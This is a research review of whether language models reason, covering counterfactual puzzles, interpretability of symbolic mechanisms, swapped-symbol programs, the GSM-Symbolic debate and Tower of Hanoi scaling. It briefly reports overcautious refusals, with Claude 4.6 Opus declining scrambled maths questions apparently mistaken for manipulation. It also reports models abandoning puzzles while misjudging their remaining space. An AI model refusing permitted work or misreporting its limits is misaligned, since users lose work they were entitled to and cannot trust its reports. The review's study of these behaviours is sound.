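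The critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in its training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West (2023), and then Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024), gave language models letter puzzles that used a reordered alphabet, which was printed in the prompt. Hodel and West's alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then f z t n should change to f z t j, because j now follows n. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer f z t o. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places instead of one, so x y l k changes to x y l b.

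Both teams found that the models did worse with shuffled alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell also tested people, whose accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. People have no practice with shuffled alphabets either, so comparing them with models answers the practice objection better than comparing two versions of a task. But it doesn't show which step the models got wrong. The solver has to notice that the last letter moves along by one place and also find the right letters in a list of 26, so a model could understand the analogy and still choose the wrong letter.

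In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu argue that this is what happened. Because language models were known to be poor at counting items in a list, the researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it often wrote code to look up the letters' positions and worked out the rest of the problem itself.

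For comparison, 196 people worked on six problems each. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than they did, but with code there was no significant difference. When GPT-4 got the answer right, it usually explained the rule correctly. Of its errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment.

These results show that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule in an alphabet it had probably never seen. They are weaker evidence that counting caused the earlier failures, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the use of code. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could write a chain of thought first and typically did. Either the code or the chain of thought could have helped. The researchers also asked again whenever the version with code declined to answer, and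 they tested it on only 120 problems, compared with 600 for the version without code.

Looking up positions also makes the problem much more familiar. As positions, x y l k is 1 2 3 4 and x y l w is 1 2 3 5, so the model can work with ordinary numbers and convert the result back into letters. Wu and colleagues had warned about this kind of shortcut, in which a model translates a changed task into its usual form. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that GPT-4 could work directly in a strange alphabet. But nobody told the model to translate the problem, and turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a standard method in mathematics. The result is still evidence that the model can solve such problems, but finding out what the network can do on its own requires a different test.

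### Variables inside a network

Webb and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot settle how models solve analogies, and that researchers also need to study the internal mechanisms. Webb later worked on such a study with another team. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how Meta's Llama3-70B follows a simple abstract rule. A prompt might contain these three groups of words, the last of them incomplete:

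- cat tree cat
- lamp rock lamp
- sun door ...

The third word repeats the first, so the missing word is "sun". The researchers call this pattern ABA. In the other pattern, ABB, the third word repeats the second. The researchers chose the words, or pieces of words, at random so the model could not rely on associations between them. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

They traced this ability to the model's attention heads, which are parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the position the model is processing. Three kinds of head work in sequence:

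- In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third word in each group with the words before it. They pass on its role, such as "same as the first word", without passing on the word itself. This role acts as a variable, like a letter in algebra.
- In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the completed groups to predict the role of the missing word.
- In the late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the current group and make it the model's answer.

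To test this account, the researchers copied the output of individual heads from one prompt to another. They designed the pairs of prompts so that a head carrying a role would have a different effect from one carrying a word. The example above could have this partner, which follows the ABB pattern:

- tree cat cat
- rock lamp lamp
- door sun ...

The answer is "sun" in both prompts, but it repeats the first word of the group in the first prompt and the second word in the second. If a researcher copies a head's output from the second prompt into the first and the head carries the word "sun", the answer will not change. If the head carries the role "same as the second word", the model should now answer "door", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the outputs of a fairly small number of heads in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "door", as the account predicts.

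To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two prompts with the same pattern but reversed the words in the last group, so that only the word differed. The heads that changed the answer this time were in later layers. They also disabled heads, and they conclude that the three kinds are necessary and sufficient for the task.

This is strong evidence that a language model can follow a rule that doesn't depend on particular words. We learn less from it about the failures in base 9 and the shuffled alphabets, where the model has to overcome a habitual answer. The ABA task has no such answer, because no particular word usually follows "sun door" in ordinary text.

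In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai note that most evidence for symbolic processing comes from simple or artificial tasks. They mainly studied a reverse dictionary task, in which a model sees descriptions paired with the matching words and then has to give the word for a new description. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should produce "moon". Llama-3.1 70B answered 75% of the questions correctly after one example and 88% after 24.

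At every layer, a network's state is a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues found that from the middle layers onwards, certain combinations of these numbers, which they call a conceptual subspace, represent how the concepts relate to one another. These relations stay much the same from layer to layer and become more stable as the prompt includes more examples. The researchers then corrupted parts of a prompt and restored only the subspace, using its values from a run with the intact prompt. In other tests, they deleted either the subspace or everything else. They conclude that the model depends on the subspace to reach its answers. The study extends the earlier work to real concepts, but it doesn't test whether a model can replace a familiar rule with a new one.

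Relations between concepts are only part of what a rule needs, because order matters too. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models avoid this by combining each element with its role, using an equation from cognitive science:

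- encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b

Here each f is a list of numbers for an element, such as a word, and each r is a list for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result without destroying its structure. For example, let A be 1 and C be 3, with (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second place. CA then becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). Adding only the letters' numbers would give 4 for both.

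McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this form to the internal states of seven language models. When they replaced a model's own states with the ones the equation produced, its behaviour changed very little. They could also make precise edits, such as moving "clever" to another role in the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", after which the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equations also worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The models therefore combine words and roles systematically, instead of storing each combination separately.

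This appears to be the research that Yale University publicised in October 2026. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), Yale linguist Tom McCoy compares the models' grasp of symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form patterns only when the viewer steps back.

Following many rules requires keeping track of which element has which role, but that isn't enough. If a prompt redefines the minus sign as addition, a model could represent 4 − 7 with both numbers in the right places and still subtract, because that is what the sign usually means.

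### Reasoning models and swapped symbols

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, made this change in a small programming language. They tested eleven models, seven of which were reasoning models. They gave each model a program and formal rules that defined every symbol, then asked for the final values of the program's variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of plus and minus, multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", and a few other pairs.

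A program starts with i = 5 and repeats i = i + 1 while i < 3. Under the ordinary rules, 5 is not less than 3, so the step never runs and i remains 5. Under the swapped rules, the program subtracts 1 while i is greater than 3, so i falls to 4 and then to 3, where the program stops.

To check comprehension, the researchers asked the models to match formal rules with plain-English descriptions. Most scored close to 100%, even with the swapped meanings. The table gives five reasoning models' accuracy on short programs that people had adapted from standard coding problems. For the last column, the researchers replaced the familiar symbols and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, a rare ancient alphabet, and defined each one in the rules.

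| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Writing out steps was not enough to overcome the habitual meanings. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, scored 78% with ordinary meanings but only 2% with swapped ones. Training as a reasoning model helped some models far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost hardly any accuracy, so a language model can follow rules that contradict its training data, at least in short programs. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

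The models' accuracy also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. The table's figures come from a notation that describes each operation in one fairly large step. In a second notation, which divides the same operations into smaller steps, QwQ's accuracy with swapped meanings fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. Since the swap was the same in both notations, a model's accuracy in either one can't be taken as a measure of its general ability to follow changed rules.

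Longer programs were harder for every model. On computer-generated programs of about 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with ordinary meanings and 26% with swapped ones. In a stricter test on the short programs, the models had to record every rule they applied and every intermediate result. Gemini got the whole record right for at most 35% of the programs, and swapping the meanings did not lower its score. So some of the difficulty comes from keeping track of many steps, whether or not the rules are familiar.

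Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) reduced that burden in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* by asking models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. With multiplication and division swapped, 5 / 0 is a valid multiplication, while 5 * 0 causes an error because it divides by zero. The models still relied on the usual meanings and did especially badly when the symbols changed. This makes it less likely that long calculations caused all the earlier failures. But the study tested only open-source models, so it left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had done best.

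Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem by itself either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports on two small models trained this way, tested on questions containing rules that contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The models' chains of thought suggested that they were repeating what they remembered instead of applying the new rule.

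The results with new symbols help answer the objection that models struggled only because they lacked practice. If that were true, the ancient characters should have been at least as hard as the swapped signs, since the models had almost certainly never seen programs written with them. The characters also made a typical short program about 75% longer in tokens. Yet every model in the table except Gemini did better with the new symbols than with the swapped ones, often by a wide margin. This suggests that the swapped symbols' familiar meanings interfered with using the new ones. People experience such interference too, so a model that shows it may still have a general procedure that habit sometimes overrides.

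The new symbols lowered the accuracy of all five models, even though they changed only the appearance of the programs and not their rules.

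## New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its re-examination

Symbolic perturbation changes only a problem's names and numbers, which is a smaller change than rewriting a program in an ancient alphabet. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, used this method to argue that language models do not really reason. Their results reached millions through social media, and sceptics still cite them. Other researchers have since rechecked the statistics and rerun the experiments, and parts of the argument have held up much better than others.

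### One question in fifty versions

The team took 100 questions from the test portion of GSM8K and turned each into a template. In one original, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls the tube held (14). The template sets a range for each number and conditions that keep the answer sensible. One question generated from it has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys, so the answer is 90. Both versions are solved by adding three numbers and subtracting the sum from the total.

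Each template produced 50 questions, which made 50 sets of 100, or 5,000 questions. The team read ten questions from every template and any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They tested 25 models, from small ones with 2 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step.

Most models did a little worse on the new versions than on the originals. Their accuracy also varied from one set of 100 questions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Changing the numbers lowered average accuracy more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

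The team also made two changes that went beyond names and numbers. First, they added clauses so that a question took longer to solve. A question about a phone call that gets cheaper after 10 minutes gained another price cut after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills above $10. Second, they added an irrelevant remark and called the resulting questions GSM-NoOp, after "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. On the kiwi question, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190.

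The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
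| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

To explain these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. They argue that changing the names in the questions would not affect how well a schoolchild who understood them did. They also suggest that some models had seen the original GSM8K questions. That is a different explanation, because a model can remember the originals and still solve new versions, as Lan and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-Math.

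The added clauses are the weakest evidence for the hypothesis. They make a question harder for anyone, and a solver who occasionally slips on a step will make more mistakes in a longer solution. o1-preview was about as accurate with two added clauses as without them. The argument therefore depends mainly on the new numbers and the irrelevant remarks.

### What a hundred questions can show

If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on questions of that kind could easily be 87% or 93%. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays by chance. For n questions and an accuracy of p, it is:

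- standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and chance can easily move a score by twice that. The 5,000 new questions give a steadier average, but Mirzadeh and colleagues compared it with a score on only 100 originals. A drop of four or five points is therefore weak evidence about any one model.

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applied this reasoning to all 25 models. Only four showed a statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Three of the four did worse on the new versions and one did better. The variation between sets is not surprising either. For Gemma2-9B, the standard deviation across the 50 sets was 3.0 points, less than the roughly 4.1 predicted by the formula above.

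Two of those four differences may come from copying errors in the published table. It lists the same accuracy on the new questions, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical scores on the new questions. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma-7b's accuracy fell by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b's fell by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6. Długosz et al. suggest other possible causes for such discrepancies, namely changes to the models or small differences in the prompts.

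In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They imagine a pupil who can solve all ten easy questions in a test and none of the ten hard ones. This pupil scores 50% every time, so it would be wrong to treat each answer as a coin toss. They likewise expect a true reasoner that solves a question to solve it again whenever only the names change, which Gemma2-9b did not consistently do.

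This is a better test of invariance than average accuracy, which can stay the same while a model gets some new questions right and an equal number of others wrong. But people also make careless mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people would make very few on such simple problems, though they did not test any people.

### Allowing for hard questions and large numbers

The imaginary pupil does point to a real weakness in the coin-toss calculation, which treats all questions as equally hard. An original and its 50 new versions share a template, so if one is hard, the others probably are too. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates an overall effect while letting each template have its own level of difficulty. In its fuller form, their equation is:

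- log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + b × variant + c × size

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the language model's general level, and u is an adjustment for the template. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of the new version. "Size" measures how large the question's numbers are.

They first fitted the equation without the size term, separately for each of 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. To see how much b depended on which questions were used, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation again. They did this 2,000 times for each model and counted an effect as significant if b had the same sign in more than 97.5% of the usable results.

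Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Testing that many models makes false alarms more likely, and after a correction for this, only the difference for Microsoft's phi-2 remained significant. Its accuracy had fallen from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other models may still have been affected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20, and the average change was a drop of about five points. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, and many belong to the same families, so the 19 drops are not independent evidence. The earlier analysis in ICLR Blogposts tried to reduce this problem by choosing one model from each of seven groups, and found weak evidence of a general decline. A modest drop is therefore likely, but the data don't show that every model had one.

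The new questions also contained larger numbers. The toy template requires a total of more than 100 and an answer of at least 85, so it cannot produce the original question, which had a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole benchmark, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Długosz's team measured size by adding the base-10 logarithms of a question's whole numbers, so multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to the score. The original toy question scores about 5.1, and the version with 238 toys scores about 7.4.

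With number size added to the equation, the effect of the new version lost its significance in four of the eight models, but this does not mean the effect disappeared. Before the adjustment, gemma-2b's odds of answering a new version correctly were 0.42 times its odds on an original. Afterwards, they were 0.49 times, so larger numbers explain only a small part of that model's drop. They seem to matter more for Phi-3.5-mini, where the same figure rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

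Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not explain the lower accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, because models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But this small difference grows over several steps. If a problem takes four equations and a mistake in any one spoils the answer, accuracy would be about two points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K.

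Długosz and colleagues tested the role of arithmetic more directly by asking the eight models to write a short Python program for each question, so that a computer did the calculations. With one version of this prompt, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new questions. Its large drop disappeared, whereas it had remained when the researchers only reworded the worked examples in English. This suggests that phi-2 could usually work out which operations to perform but made mistakes in the calculations.

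For gemma-2-9b and the mathematics model Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues conclude that these two models were probably repeating learned patterns, but acknowledge that models can be sensitive to a prompt's format for other reasons. Their study covers only models with up to 27 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about the leading models of 2024. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed.

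Both sets of critics argue that a wrong sum should not count as a failure of reasoning. That seems fair if "reasoning" means choosing the right steps, but a model can add wrongly and choose a wrong step on the same question. On the question with 238 toys, a small Mistral model added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted in the wrong order, taking 238 from 158 to get −80, and answered that the question contained an error.

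### A remark that changes nothing

Sampling error cannot explain the results of GSM-NoOp, which adds remarks to the original questions. According to ICLR Blogposts, all 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the originals. The dispute is about whether the models were wrong to use the added remarks.

People usually mention a detail because it matters. Someone who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average might conclude that those five shouldn't be counted, especially in a school problem, where most numbers are needed for the answer. On this view, the model understood the situation but misjudged what the questioner wanted.

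Researchers tested this explanation in a replication in March 2026. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to add an irrelevant remark to 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which produced 945 usable questions. They found almost the same drop as Mirzadeh and colleagues had. They then kept only the questions whose remarks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

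GPT-5.5 approved only 117 of the 945 questions. A test with so few questions could miss a drop of three or four points but not one of 30, so the result is strong evidence that these models can ignore some irrelevant remarks.

The result is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the original drop, because the selection may have favoured questions that models find easy. A model that recognises a remark as irrelevant will probably ignore it when solving the problem, and other models, trained on much the same text, may recognise the same remarks. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the remarks and approved 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The two models agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the result does not depend on one model's judgement,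 but both judges were language models.

Some of the rejected remarks also look harmless. One was that bags of the same kind had held a different weight last season. A careful reader would probably use the current weight, so a model that used the old one would be making a mistake. Human judges could decide which remarks are fair, and giving the problems to people could show how often the remarks mislead them.

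Mirzadeh and colleagues' examples include both clear and arguable errors. In one of the clear cases, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper, and the question gives the current price of each. It asks what he should pay now and adds that, because of inflation, prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which would have been last year's price.

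They also gave models a prompt with eight worked examples from GSM-NoOp, each with a solution that ignored the irrelevant remark. If the models had only misjudged the questioner's intentions, these examples should have helped, but Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against the ambiguity explanation, at least for these small models.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides another check using the same 100 original questions. A language model added irrelevant sentences, and automatic checks removed any that altered the problem or seemed relevant to it. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives more weight to questions whose text changed more.

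| Model | Original questions | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| phi4-mini | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Three models' scores held steady, but gpt-4o-mini's fell by about a fifth of a point even though the added sentences had passed the checks. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain every drop of this kind. General weakness does not explain them all either, because phi4-mini's score started much lower and did not fall.

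Golsefid also wrote questions that have no answer. The models flagged missing essential information more than 90% of the time, but o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini flagged impossible premises in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a number. The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models flagged missing information under the same instructions. The calculated answers fit Mirzadeh and colleagues' observation that models tend to turn statements into calculations without considering what they mean. They also show that a model can be good at ignoring irrelevant sentences and still calculate an answer from an impossible premise.

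### Harder problems and newer models

GSM8K has become too easy to reveal much about the best models, so researchers have moved on to competition mathematics. They have also made similar edits to logic puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves, and to paired questions about the order of items.

GSM-Symbolic leaves the solution method unchanged, so a model can pass by recognising the type of problem and filling in the new numbers. In 2025, Huang, Guo and colleagues addressed this limitation with MATH-Perturb, which edits difficult competition problems. Its simple edits preserve the original method, while its hard edits change the problem so that the method no longer works.

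Some changes to a problem require a new method, while others don't. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a solver can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Pairing still works if 100 becomes 200. If the question asks for the sum of the squares instead, the pairs no longer have equal totals and the solver needs another method, even though only a few words have changed.

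On MATH-Perturb, o1-mini's accuracy was about 16 points lower after hard edits than after simple ones. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted the problem. This resembles the failures in base 9. However, a new method may also be harder to carry out, so habit may not explain the whole drop.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions without changing the underlying problems. Their 13 transformations included reversing the order of the words or the letters within each word, writing the text back and forth across a grid, and mixing in the text of a second problem. The prompt explained how to undo every transformation except one, which added "not not" before some words. A person with pen and paper could recover the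 original text in every case.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% across the transformations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models did far worse, with drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. Refusals count as wrong answers, but they don't show whether the model could have solved the problems.

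Even the drops without refusals are hard to interpret, because the models had to decode the text before they could start on the mathematics. Qwen3's accuracy fell to zero when the researchers interleaved two problems letter by letter. A token often contains several letters, so a model can fail a task that depends on single letters before it reaches the mathematics. All the models did fairly well when the changes affected whole words but not the order of the text. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it ran past a length limit, which could penalise a model for decoding slowly.

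High scores on scrambled questions also call for caution, because a model that decodes the text has the original question and numbers and may remember the answer from training. Scrambling therefore does not control for contamination as GSM-Symbolic does. GPT-5.4's small drop in score is good evidence that it can handle strange presentation, but testing whether it can solve unfamiliar versions requires new numbers.

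Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, combine new numbers with harder problems. They are turning 180 olympiad-level questions into templates, half of them based on previously unpublished problems. In one, the lengths of a triangle's sides become variables, and a short program computes the correct answer for each new triangle. They report that some versions systematically mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. The organisers look for versions that cause failures, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

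Their competition tests whether anyone can predict these failures. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and predict, partly from the model's internal activity, whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a simple program that read the model's internal state was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time.

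## One rule at growing sizes: Tower of Hanoi and ordering chains

Symbolic perturbation changes the numbers in a problem but leaves its length about the same. A stricter, related test keeps the rule fixed and makes the problem bigger. A child who can add in columns can add longer numbers by repeating the same steps. Likewise, a model that has learned a rule, and not just a set of worked examples, should be able to solve larger versions of a problem. But a longer solution also leaves more room for mistakes, as do the clauses added to GSM-Symbolic questions.

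### Four puzzles that grow

The best-known test of this kind came from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in June 2025. Some of the team had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on four puzzles of adjustable size.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver moves all the disks except the largest to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

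The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line; Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks; and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The team mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, and a program checked every move.

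On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter again near the point of collapse, even though the models had most of their token allowance left. When the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

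### Long answers and impossible crossings

A reply from the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the experiment had measured how much text a model could output. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. Listing a move takes about ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for the solution to 12 disks but not 13. The table uses that estimate of tokens per move. Its last two columns give the calculated chance that a solver would finish without a mistake if every move carried the same independent risk of error.

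| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | No mistakes, at 1 error per 100 moves | No mistakes, at 1 error per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero | practically zero |

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted every such attempt as a failure.

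The third objection was that a model that doesn't list every move may still be able to state the method. One model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". In a few trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and its solution is widely available online.

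In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Accuracy still collapsed at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes only 100 to 250 moves and fits well within the token limit. Lawsen concedes that these solutions would fit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. But on eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, which a shortage of space can't easily explain.

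In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain the Hanoi collapse. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at around eight disks, so output limits don't explain the collapse, at least for that model.

The River Crossing result held up less well. Shojaee and colleagues had found failures with as few as three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with that size, and with a boat for four it got 100 pairs across. The 100-pair puzzle can be solved in 197 trips by repeatedly sending two pairs over and one pair back. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure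 of a puzzle's difficulty.

### Giving up and slipping up

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the shrinking chains of thought. It retested six reasoning models on puzzles with up to 12 disks and sorted the failures into two kinds. In some, the model abandoned the puzzle, writing that it would take too much space. In the others, it attempted a solution and got it wrong.

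| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Apple's team relied mainly on the two models at the top. When a model's output mentioned a lack of space, its estimate of the tokens it had used was about 24% too high, and otherwise it was 19% too low. Training a model on solutions without such remarks cut the behaviour by more than half. Much of the drop in how much the models wrote was therefore a habit that training could change, not a fixed limit on what they could work out. However, giving up less often doesn't guarantee success, since nearly 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were wrong solutions.

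Why would a model that knows the method get it wrong? Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute the mistakes to noise. At each step the model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from a long text, and it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In its simplest form, their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is:

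- a = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

Here r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The noise is the same at every length, yet a graph of accuracy would appear to show a sudden collapse.

They tested this on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, asking for only the first c moves. They numbered the disks in random order, so that the models couldn't repeat a memorized solution, and supplied a rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the curve well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

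Shojaee and colleagues at Apple and the team of Raju and Netrapalli both observed that models fail even when given the algorithm, but they drew opposite conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues think a solver that can't carry out the steps it is given has a deeper problem than one that can't find them. Raju and Netrapalli hold that a model with the rule in its prompt has no reasoning left to do, so its mistakes can't be failures of reasoning. More Hanoi results won't settle this, because the two groups disagree about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning.

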